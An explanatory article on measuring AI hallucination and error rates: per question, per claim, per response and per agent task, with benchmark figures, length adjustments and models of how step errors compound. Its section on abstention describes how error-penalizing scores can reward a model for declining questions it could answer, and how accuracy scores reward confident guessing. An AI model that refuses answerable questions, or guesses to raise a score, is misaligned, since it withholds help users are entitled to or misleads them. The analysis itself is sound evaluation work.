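GPT-5.5 missed 43% of the questions and gave a wrong answer to 86% of those, so it was wrong on about 37% of all questions. It gave partial answers or abstained on the other 6% of all questions. Its error rate per attempt was 39%. These figures fit the overall benchmark score of 20 (57% correct minus 37% wrong) reported in a newsletter article, *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*.

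Being wrong on 37% of difficult questions is still a poor result, and other models made fewer errors. The same article gives scores of 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 26 for Claude Opus 4.7, with hallucination rates of 50% and 36%. By the formula above, Gemini answered 55% of questions correctly and 22% wrongly, while Opus answered 46% correctly and 20% wrongly. So GPT-5.5 answered only about two more questions in 100 correctly than Gemini, but about 15 more wrongly.

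The two competitors' ranking also reverses. Opus's error rate is clearly lower than Gemini's per miss (36% against 50%), but slightly higher per attempt (30% against 29%, leaving out partial answers). Gemini attempted more questions and got enough of the extra ones right to keep up its accuracy per attempt.

Changes over time need the same conversion. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. With GPT-6 Astra's accuracy at 63%, wrong answers fell from about 38% of all questions to 19%, so the article's summary that the newer model hallucinates half as much also holds per question. Most of the 19-point drop came from guessing less, since on balance about four points became right answers and the other 15 became abstentions or partial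 answers.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

OpenAI says models guess this much because most tests encourage it. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing, guessing can only raise the score. In OpenAI's example, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of guessing it. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses would get about three right and 997 wrong. A model that always abstains would get none right and none wrong, and would rank below the guesser on an accuracy leaderboard.

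The SimpleQA results show the same pattern with real models. By accuracy, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini, 24% to 22%. It attempted 99% of the questions, compared with 48% for the newer model, and the extra attempts came with only 2 more percentage points of right answers and 49 more of wrong ones. Because these are different models, the two-point gap doesn't measure exactly how much o4-mini gained by guessing, but the gain was evidently small.

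OpenAI proposes penalizing confident errors more than abstentions and giving partial credit for appropriate expressions of uncertainty. It adds that a few extra tests scored this way would not be enough, because developers would still aim for high scores on the many accuracy-based tests. The SimpleQA figures are consistent with this argument about incentives, but they don't show how much of the guessing comes from the way tests are scored.

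The effect of a penalty on a model that wants the highest score is simple to work out. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If the model has a probability q of being right, answering earns q − λ(1 − q) points on average. This is positive only when

q > λ / (1 + λ)

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model should always answer. With a penalty of 1, as in the AA-Omniscience Net Score, it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 9, only when it is more than 90% sure.

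### When abstaining is the easy way out

Penalizing errors can wrongly reward a model for declining questions it could have answered. Kalai and colleagues (2025) note in *Why language models hallucinate* that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. Its error rates per question and per miss are zero, and its error rate per attempt is undefined because it attempts nothing.

Real leaderboards show a milder version of this. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience in September 2026, at 1%. The low rate may reflect good judgment, since OpenAI points out that it can be easier for a small model to identify what it can't answer. A model that can't understand any Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one that understands a little has to estimate how confident to be. But nobody would choose a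 model for factual questions based on that 1% rate alone.

The Net Score handles this better because it also gives credit for right answers. A model that always abstains scores zero, compared with the 54 that Carbon earned with its 5% of wrong answers. If a well-calibrated model is 60% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions and answers them all, it gets about 60 right and 40 wrong, for a Net Score of 20. Its rate per miss is 100%, the worst possible, even though abstaining on every question would have given its user no answers at all.

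Artificial Analysis also combines several tests into an overall Intelligence Index, in which AA-Omniscience accuracy has a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the rate per miss) a weight of 5%. How sure a model must be for answering to raise its expected score depends on its existing results. An extra wrong answer raises the rate per miss by more when the model has fewer misses, and an extra right answer also raises it, because it removes a miss from the denominator. At the accuracies and rates in the table, answering one more question would raise Carbon's expected score if it were more than about 58% sure, but Opus would have to be about 84% sure. It is hard to see why a user would want the more knowledgeable model to be so much more reluctant to answer the same question.

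The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. A librarian looking for leads may welcome an answer with a 30% chance of being right if checking it takes a few seconds. A pharmacist asking about a dose may want no answer unless it is at least 99% likely to be right. Artificial Analysis (2025) similarly distinguishes factual questions, where it holds that a model should never make things up, from work such as coding new features, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful.

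Right, wrong and abstention rates also can't show how many abstentions were needless. To find out, an evaluator would have to make the model answer the questions it had declined and count how many it got right. If gpt-5-thinking-mini got only a few percent of its declined SimpleQA questions right, users missed very few correct answers because it abstained, but if it got half right, they missed correct answers to about a quarter of the whole test.

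A model could give some of these lost answers with a warning. "Probably 1884, but I'm not certain" is more useful than no answer and less misleading than "1884" alone. But none of AA-Omniscience's four grades records how sure the model said it was, so the warning earns no extra credit.

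## Errors per response

The response error rate is the share of responses that contain at least one error. It suits readers who rely on a whole answer, such as someone who asks a chatbot about a visa rule and then books a flight, because it is the chance that the answer contains something false. It also suits an editor who has to check every answer, because it is the share of answers that will need a correction. The claim error rate is more useful to a lawyer who needs only one claim from an answer and can look that claim up.

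The rate counts an answer with one error the same as an answer with ten, so reducing an answer's errors from ten to one doesn't lower it. The rate also tends to rise with answer length, so a model can lower it by writing less, with no gain in knowledge.

### Four models on ChatGPT traffic

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published claim and response error rates for the same answers. It used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, enabled web browsing, and had another model look for minor and major factual errors. The first three figures in each row below come from the system card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The last column is the number of correct claims divided by the share of claims that are correct.

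| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | All claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 8.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 7.8 |

OpenAI compares each new model with its predecessor. The claim error rate of gpt-5-thinking is 65% lower than o3's, and its response error rate is 78% lower. Compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-main has a 26% lower claim error rate and a 44% lower response error rate.

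Oddly, the response error rate fell by more than the claim error rate in both cases. If answers keep the same number of claims and errors are independent, it should fall by less, because some of the corrected claims are in answers that still contain another error. The most likely reason is that only the claim error rate includes minor errors, and the new models may have cut major errors more than minor ones.

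Shorter answers probably helped as well. If GPT-4o had made 6.5 claims per answer, like gpt-5-main, with the same chance of a major error in each claim, its response error rate would have been about 17.5% instead of 20.6%, assuming errors are independent. By this estimate, about a third of gpt-5-main's nine-point improvement came from making fewer claims. Its users also got 13% fewer correct claims per answer, which the two error rates alone do not show.

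The grader is a weak point in these figures. OpenAI had people independently judge claims that the grader had extracted, and their judgments matched the grader's on 75% of the claims. The grader marked 87% of o3's claims as true, so marking them all true would have produced higher agreement. Either the sample contained more doubtful claims than usual, or the people and the grader were finding different errors. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tends to correctly identify more errors than people do.

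A grader's mistakes also affect the two rates differently. If the grader wrongly reports a major error in 1% of true claims, the claim error rate rises by about one percentage point. But among responses with eight claims, all true, about 8% would wrongly count as faulty. A missed major error changes the response error rate only if the grader finds no other major error in that response.

### When two models change places

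o3 is slightly more accurate than GPT-4o per claim, with errors in 12.7% of claims against 12.9%, but slightly less accurate per response, with a major error in 22.0% of responses against 20.6%.

Under independence, the condition for such a reversal is easy to derive. Let model A have the lower claim error rate, p_A, and write n_A claims per response, while model B has a claim error rate of p_B and writes n_B claims. The chance that a response has no error is (1 − p)^n, so A has the higher response error rate when

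(1 − p_A)^n_A < (1 − p_B)^n_B

Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

n_A / n_B > ln(1 − p_B) / ln(1 − p_A)

For low error rates, the right-hand side is close to p_B/p_A. The condition then becomes n_A × p_A > n_B × p_B, which means A's average response contains more false claims than B's.

With the published claim error rates, the right-hand side is 1.017, so o3 would average more false claims per response than GPT-4o if it made over 1.7% more claims per response. It made about 13% more, and its average response contained 1.1 false claims, compared with 1.0 for GPT-4o. If o3's claim error rate had been half of GPT-4o's, it would have had to make more than twice as many claims to average more false ones per response.

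This calculation counts every error, whereas the published response error rates count only major ones. The comparison also depends on clustering, because a model whose errors are concentrated in fewer responses can make more errors and still have fewer faulty responses. The response error rate equals the number of false claims per response (n × p) divided by k, the average number of false claims in a faulty response. A therefore has the higher rate whenever n_A × p_A / k_A > n_B × p_B / k_B.

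The reversal may also be due to chance. OpenAI's chart has no error bars or sample sizes, and the gaps are only 0.2 and 1.4 percentage points. OpenAI would have needed about 6,600 responses from each model to distinguish the larger gap from chance at the usual 95% level, or probably fewer if both models answered the same prompts. Distinguishing the smaller gap would take more than 200,000 independent claims from each. An OpenAI spokesperson said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*), and both gaps are smaller than that.

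On other prompts, o3 was much worse than GPT-4o per claim. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, o3's claim error rate was 5.9% on the half of LongFact that asks about concepts, 7.9% on the half that asks about specific objects, and 24.2% on FActScore's biographies. GPT-4o's rates were 0.9%, 1.1% and 5.6%. With browsing, o3's rates fell to 4.5%, 5.1% and 5.7%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. That chart doesn't include GPT-4o, so we can't tell from it whether browsing or the choice of prompts explains why o3 did better on ChatGPT traffic.

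According to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more*, OpenAI had already explained o3's errors by saying that the model makes more claims overall, and therefore more correct ones and more hallucinated ones.

### Why o3's rate is 22% and not 70%

If o3's errors were independent, a 12.7% claim error rate and 8.8 claims per response would mean that about 70% of its responses contained at least one error. OpenAI reports that 22% contain a major error. The gap could arise because many faulty responses contain only minor errors, or because the false claims are concentrated in a few responses.

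The table shows how large each effect would have to be if it were the only explanation. The severity column gives the share of false claims that would have to be major if major errors were independent. The clustering column gives the number of false claims that the average faulty response would have to contain if every error were major.

| Model | Predicted under independence | Published | Severity alone: major share of wrong claims | Clustering alone: false claims per faulty response |
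|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 29% | 4.8% | 14% | 7.1 |
| o3 | 70% | 22.0% | 22% | 5.1 |
| gpt-5-main | 48% | 11.6% | 19% | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 20.6% | 23% | 4.9 |

Clustering alone is an unlikely explanation, at least for gpt-5-thinking. If it were the only cause, the model's faulty responses would average 7.1 false claims, while its average response has only 7.5 claims in total. Almost every claim in the faulty responses would have to be false, unless those responses were far longer than the rest. So some of the errors must be minor. Severity alone is possible but also unlikely, because one wrong claim often leads to others, as in the memos.

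Many combinations fit the data equally well. If 40% of o3's wrong claims were major, for example, each faulty response would contain two major errors on average. Uneven response length also lowers the predicted share of responses with an error. If half of o3's responses had two claims and the other half about 15.6, the average would still be 8.8, but the share predicted under independence would fall from 70% to 56%.

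OpenAI could separate severity from clustering by also publishing the share of claims with a major error. Multiplying that share by the number of claims per response and dividing by the response error rate would give the average number of major errors in a faulty response.

### GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) again reported the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with a major error. It described GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with or slightly better than its predecessors. The values are in charts, and Lyubimova gives them as follows.

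| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Between the two cards, the claim error rate of GPT-5 Thinking (gpt-5-thinking in the August card) fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, while its response error rate rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of older models and may differ slightly from those at launch. These changes are too large to be called slight, so OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the grader or the way it splits answers into claims.

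The bounds for responses of equal length suggest that the way the grader split responses into claims changed. If 1.1% of claims are wrong and 7.3% of responses contain a major error, responses must average at least 6.6 claims, even if every error is major and no two share a response. If only about a fifth of the errors were major, as the severity column suggests for the older models, the average would have to be more than 30 claims, compared with the about 7.5 that the grader found in August. Neither rate shows whether GPT-5 Thinking itself changed between August and December.

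OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), reports only the response-level result and makes it sound more impressive. With search, 93.9% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers had no errors, compared with 91.2% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. The share of answers with errors therefore fell from 8.8% to 6.1%, and OpenAI describes such answers as 30% less common. Without search, the share fell only from 12.7% to 12.0%. OpenAI adds that claim-level error rates are far lower.

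The 8.8% for GPT-5.1 matches the major-error rate Lyubimova gives, so "without errors" in the announcement probably means without major errors. An answer with a wrong middle initial or a slightly wrong date might still count as having no errors.

People who quote the figures can also leave out the error unit. A blog article, *GPT‑5.2* (2025), relays a Mashable report that GPT-5.2 Thinking "averages 10.9% hallucinations", compared with 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 16.8% for GPT-5. The article doesn't say what the percentages are shares of. The 12.7% matches GPT-5.1's share of faulty answers without search, so these are almost certainly response error rates. A reader who took them for claim error rates would expect about one in nine of GPT-5.2's claims to be false.

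A model with a low error rate per claim can still give many answers that contain errors. OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing had a hallucination rate below 1% in five fields, including law and finance. OpenAI's earlier use of the term suggests that this is a rate per claim. If so, and if errors are independent, a rate of 0.9% would mean that about one in six answers of 20 claims contains at least one error.

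The baseline safety evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) no longer have a section on hallucinations. The results are instead in the launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, which reports that the model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's and its responses 18% less likely to contain any error. OpenAI had also changed the test set to prompts on which users had flagged factual errors. A response to such a prompt may contain several errors, and correcting one of them doesn't make it error-free. If answers stayed the same length and errors were independent, the two figures would be consistent if about 79% of GPT-5.2's responses had contained an error. If only 40% had, GPT-5.4 would have to make about 16% more claims per response for both figures to hold.

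### GPT-5.5: 23% per claim, 3% per response

The gap between per-claim and per-response improvement was wider for the next model, GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), on conversations flagged by users, GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5's tendency to make more claims per response.

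A hypothetical example shows that this explanation is possible. Suppose that errors are independent, that the older model makes ten claims per response and gets 5% of them wrong, and that the newer model's claim error rate is 23% lower, at 3.85%.

| Model | Claims per response | Claim error rate | Responses with an error | False claims per response | True claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
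| Older | 10 | 5% | 40.1% | 0.50 | 9.5 |
| Newer, same length | 10 | 3.85% | 32.5% | 0.39 | 9.6 |
| Newer, longer | 12.6 | 3.85% | 38.9% | 0.48 | 12.1 |

If the newer model's responses were as long as the older model's, its response error rate would be 19% lower. With about 12.6 claims per response, the rate is only 3% lower. Readers who want more information still benefit, because they get 2.6 extra true claims at almost no extra risk. But anyone who has to check every claim has about a quarter more to check and is almost as likely to find an error as before.

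This explanation requires a smaller increase in length if GPT-5.4 made errors more often. GPT-5.5 would have to make about 26% more claims if 10% of GPT-5.4's responses contained an error, 21% more if 80% did, and 10% more if 95% did. OpenAI picked these conversations because they are prone to hallucination, so a high error rate for GPT-5.4 is quite possible, and the required increase may be smaller than the example suggests.

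OpenAI's wording is ambiguous as well. Taken literally, "23% more likely to be factually correct" means that the share of correct claims rose by a factor of 1.23. GPT-5.4's share could then have been at most 81%, since the new share can't exceed 100%. If it was 75%, GPT-5.5's would be about 92%, and the claim error rate would have fallen by more than two thirds. If GPT-5.4 made eight claims per response, GPT-5.5 would have to make about 26 for the response error rate to fall by only 3%. OpenAI mentioned only a tendency to make more claims, and would probably have used stronger wording if the number had tripled.

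The more natural reading is that claims were 23% less likely to be wrong, which matches OpenAI's earlier wording for GPT-5.4. "3% less often" could also mean a drop of three percentage points rather than 3% of the earlier rate. In the example, the newer model's responses would then have to average about 11.8 claims instead of 12.6. Publishing the underlying rates in the text would have removed both ambiguities.

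### Repeated errors in place of a claim rate

OpenAI then stopped reporting claim error rates for this test. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the share of responses with any error and the share that repeat the specific error a user had flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models, made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same two measures. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat a flagged error, with the largest gains at very low reasoning settings. OpenAI warns that the test conversations are especially prone to hallucination, so the rates should be much higher than in ordinary use.

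A count of repeated errors depends less on response length. The grader checks each conversation for one known mistake, so a longer answer doesn't add errors to count, although it may be more likely to touch on the flagged point. However, the measure covers only mistakes that users noticed and reported, so it misses plausible false claims that nobody questioned. The original model would probably not repeat every flagged error if it answered again, so a new model's repeat rate means little without the old model's rate on a fresh attempt.

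Without a claim error rate or a count of claims, it is also hard to tell whether a model became more accurate or just wrote less. The same cards give average answer lengths for HealthBench, a test of health questions. Sol's answers averaged 1,764 characters, 24% shorter than GPT-5.5's average of 2,313. If Sol's answers to flagged conversations also had 24% fewer claims, a response error rate of 40% would have fallen to about 32% with no change in accuracy per claim. Sol's "slightly fewer" errors could therefore come entirely from shorter answers. Astra's health answers averaged 1,760 characters, almost the same as Sol's, so length is a less likely explanation for its improvement. Health answers may not be typical of the flagged conversations, though.

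The Astra launch also showed that a hallucination rate means little without a denominator. Forlini compared archived copies of the announcement and found that Astra's hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% and back, and Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the figures would be its best estimate of how the available models performed.

Forlini doesn't give the error unit. If 4.2% is the share of responses with an error, about one answer in 24 contains one. If it is the share of claims that are wrong, and errors are independent, about 35% of ten-claim answers would contain at least one error. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers quoted by Forlini, criticized the system card for omitting nearly all details of OpenAI's internal hallucination test, including the number of test items.

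### Adjusting for length: HealthBench

An evaluator can correct a score for length instead of reporting length beside it. Since the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI has done this for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own list of grading criteria. Longer answers have an advantage on HealthBench because they have more chances to meet a criterion that earns points, whereas they have a disadvantage when a model is judged by its response error rate.

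OpenAI estimated the effect by running several of its models at different verbosity settings and fitting a straight line. The GPT-5.5 card reports that answers of 2,000 characters get no adjustment. On the main version of the test, a score out of 100 loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters above that length and gains the same amount for every 500 below it.

| Model | Mean length (characters) | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
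|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest unadjusted score of the five models and the lowest adjusted score. Before adjustment, the models with longer answers rank higher in every case. This is a good reason to make some correction for length, since the quality of medical answers is unlikely to track their length so closely. OpenAI also argues that long answers can raise scores artificially and that needlessly long ones are less useful to patients and clinicians.

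However, GPT-5.1's rank depends heavily on the size of the correction. It loses first place to GPT-5 with any penalty above about 0.4 points per 500 characters, but falls to last only above about 2.2. At 1.5 points, half of OpenAI's figure, it would be practically tied with GPT-5.5 for third. So GPT-5.1 isn't the best of the five even if OpenAI's estimate is much too high, but it is the worst only if that estimate is roughly right.

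OpenAI's earlier results allow a rough check of that estimate. In the GPT-5.4 card, GPT-5.4 scored 62.6 with answers averaging 3,311 characters. In the GPT-5.5 card, GPT-5.4's answers were about 1,000 characters shorter and its unadjusted score was 6.9 points lower. OpenAI had also updated its implementation of the test in between. GPT-5.2's answers barely changed in length and its score fell by 2.6 points, so the update may account for about that much of GPT-5.4's drop. If length explains the remaining 4.3 points or so, the penalty is about 2.1 points per 500 characters, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 would nearly tie for last place. This comparison uses only two models, and the update may have affected them differently. It supports a substantial penalty, but perhaps a smaller one than OpenAI's.

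There are also objections to adjusting at all. OpenAI says that longer answers may be better when the extra information is valuable, but a linear penalty deducts as much for a warning about a drug interaction as for a repeated disclaimer of the same length. OpenAI derived the penalty from its own models, so it may not suit those of other developers. It also can't be right for very short answers, because an empty one would gain 12 points. An adjusted score estimates how good the answer would have been at 2,000 characters. This is useful for comparing models, but less useful for someone deciding whether to use GPT-5.1 as it is, because patients receive the answer the model actually writes.

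The length correction for one test doesn't apply to another. OpenAI's penalty per 500 characters is 3.92 points on the harder version of HealthBench, 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, which covers use by clinicians, and only 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus.

Adjustment can also change whether newer models seem to be improving. Sol's unadjusted HealthBench score is lower than GPT-5.5's, 55.6 against 58.4, but its adjusted score is slightly higher, 57.0 against 56.5. Astra's unadjusted score of 56.9 is well below the 63.1 that GPT-5 got with much longer answers, but its adjusted score of 58.3 is slightly above GPT-5's 57.7. On HealthBench Professional, Astra leads GPT-5 either way, by 68.2 to 51.0 before adjustment and by 64.7 to 46.2 after it. OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring further progress because it believes the main test is close to the point where noise hides any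 improvement.

Evaluators could similarly adjust a response error rate by estimating what it would be if every model made the same number of claims. With eight claims per response, and assuming that major errors are independent, the rate is about 20.2% for o3 and 21.1% for GPT-4o. The reversal disappears, and o3 is slightly better on both measures. This comparison is fairer if a developer can make o3 write less without making it less accurate. For someone who uses o3 as it is, the relevant figure is still the original 22.0%, because they get the longer answers.

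## From errors per step to errors per task

An agent completes a task in a sequence of steps, such as searching, opening files, running code and editing the result. To get from a step error rate to a task error rate, people often just multiply the success rates of the steps. By this calculation, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete a 100-step task with probability 0.99^100, or 37%, and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts.

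The same formula can be turned round. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write p for the step success rate and calculate the length H at which an agent's task success rate drops to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With the task success rate s at 50%, an agent that gets 99% of steps right can complete a task of 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can complete 693. Sinha and colleagues conclude that a gain too small to notice on a short test can multiply the length of task an agent can finish, while pessimists cite the same formula to argue that long tasks are out of reach.

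Both arguments depend on four premises: every step has the same error rate, errors are independent, any error ruins the task, and the number of steps is known.

### How the premises fail

Differences in difficulty between steps matter little if the hard steps are spread evenly across tasks. If 90 steps of every task never fail and the other ten fail 10% of the time, the average error rate is still 1%, and the task succeeds 35% of the time instead of 37%. Differences between tasks matter more, as differences between memos did. If steps never fail in half of the tasks and fail 2% of the time in the other half, the average is again 1%, but 57% of tasks succeed.

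Errors are also rarely independent, and as with the memos, this makes the formula too pessimistic if any error ruins the task. Suppose an agent errs on 0.5% of steps until its first mistake and on 5% of steps after that. Over many runs of 100 steps, its average error rate is about 1.5%, so the formula predicts 23% success. But 61% of runs contain no error. The later errors raise the average, but they happen in runs that have already failed. An evaluator who wants to predict task success should therefore measure the error rate only on steps with no earlier error in the run.

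The number of steps in a task, like the number of claims in a memo, depends partly on how you count them. Grouping the 100 actions into blocks of five gives 20 steps, each with a 4.9% error rate, and the same 37% success rate for the task. Combining the error rate from one way of counting with the number of steps from another gives the wrong success rate.

The number of steps also depends on the agent. METR, an organization that tests AI agents, notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents take fewer actions than people, partly because they can often write code in one go. At an error rate of 1% per step, an agent that needs only 40 steps for the same job succeeds 67% of the time. The formula gives a lower success rate for an agent that adds ten steps to check its work, even if those checks are why it succeeds.

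### Catching errors

The premise that any error ruins the task is the one that changes the result most. Coding agents run tests and read error messages, and they often repair what they broke. Let e be the step error rate and c the share of errors that the agent catches and repairs in time. Then the success rate over n steps is

(1 − e(1 − c))^n

If e is 1% and the agent repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of steps end in a fatal error, and a task of 100 steps succeeds 90% of the time instead of 37%. The success rate falls to 37% only at 1,000 steps. Making a tenth as many errors would have the same effect, so readers can infer little about task success from a step error rate unless they also know what fraction of errors the agent repairs.

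Repairs add few steps. An agent makes about one error in 100 steps, so even if each repair takes five more steps, the success rate is still 90%. A bigger problem is that the agent can't undo some errors, such as sending a wrong email. If one error in five can't be undone and the agent catches nine in ten of the rest, the success rate falls to 76%.

Recovery from errors seems to have been important to agents' progress on longer tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) attributes the growing length of tasks that agents can complete mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

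Once an agent can repair errors, it succeeds substantially less often if one error makes others more likely. Suppose the agent still repairs nine errors in ten, but its first error, even if repaired, raises its error rate from 1% to 5% for the rest of the task. Its chance of success over 100 steps drops from 90% to 80%. If the error rate rises to 20% instead, the chance drops to 58%.

### Do errors lead to more errors?

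Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models had to answer without reasoning first.

All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would produce this result. However, the total starts at zero, so the first turn requires a lookup but no real addition. The greater difficulty of later turns may explain part of the gap in accuracy between them and the first.

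Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text the model has to process. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy also fell as the history contained more errors.

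Because the test manipulates the history directly, it is good evidence that errors cause further errors in these models. But self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B rarely got through 15 turns. A run counts as a success only if it contains no mistakes, and before the first mistake the history contains no errors to cause more. The effect matters in tasks where an agent can recover from mistakes.

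The effect also disappeared in the Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: reinforcement learning may train models to aim for success instead of continuing a pattern, and the context no longer includes their earlier reasoning. Removing the history also helped models that don't reason, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

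In a separate test, models received many words at once and had to give only the final sum. Sinha and colleagues looked for the largest number of words each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent and equally likely at each step, these results would imply that GPT-5 is right on 99.99% of steps and Claude on 99.95%. A step-level test would have to include tens of thousands of steps to distinguish the two reliably, even though GPT-5 can handle lists five times as long. These models are now old. The result also may not carry over to work in which each step depends on the last, because a model can split a long sum into parts and add them separately.

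### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, instead left the model's error rate much as it was and corrected errors at every step. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

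Each call to the model, the small and cheap gpt-4.1-mini, covered one move. The prompt contained the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability p and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, the correct answer wins with probability

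1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Meyerson and colleagues report error rates on the order of 1 in 1,000 calls when the model's responses were short. If the rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 and errors are independent, the formula gives the following results for the whole puzzle.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a move is wrong | Chance that all moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
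| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The system ran with k = 3 and completed the puzzle without an error. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so in theory much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step. The error rate per call stays at about 1 in 1,000, but voting makes the error rate per move extremely small.

Voting works only if repeated calls fail on different moves. If the model gives the same wrong answer more than half the time at just one of the million positions, adding votes makes that error more likely. In a trial on 10,000 random moves, no move went wrong in both of two runs. That rules out a strong tendency to repeat errors, but a sample of 10,000 could easily miss a few unusually hard moves in a million. The full run contained some, including one that took 18 rounds of voting. The first two votes were also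 both wrong on more moves than they would be if errors were independent. Discarding very long or badly formatted answers, which were often signs of confused reasoning, removed some of these repeated errors.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. A short description of the position contains everything the model needs for the next move, the supplied strategy allows only one correct move, and a program can count votes by looking for exact matches. The error rate also stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew. An agent repairing a large program, by contrast, has to decide what the steps are, may need to remember why an earlier attempt failed, and can often choose between several good edits that don't match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues assume that someone has already defined the steps and leave open how to find a good division automatically. Their result refutes the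 claim that a fixed error rate per model call must ruin a long task, but it is much weaker evidence about how often agents succeed at long tasks that nobody has divided up for them.

### Hours of human work as a unit

METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, which avoids counting steps. Most of its tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the result. METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience to attempt them. For most tasks, it uses the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

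Each agent attempts each task about six times. METR then fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is human time and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the success rate is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The error unit is the run, and human time is only a way of sorting tasks by difficulty. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent works. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

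METR also restricts what counts as one task. It treats solving 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the work splits into independent pieces. An agent that solves 99% of such problems gets about 990 of them right, but it would almost always fail if the whole set counted as one task and every answer had to be correct.

In March 2025 the longest 50% horizon was about an hour. In METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new set of harder tasks. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had earlier found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019.

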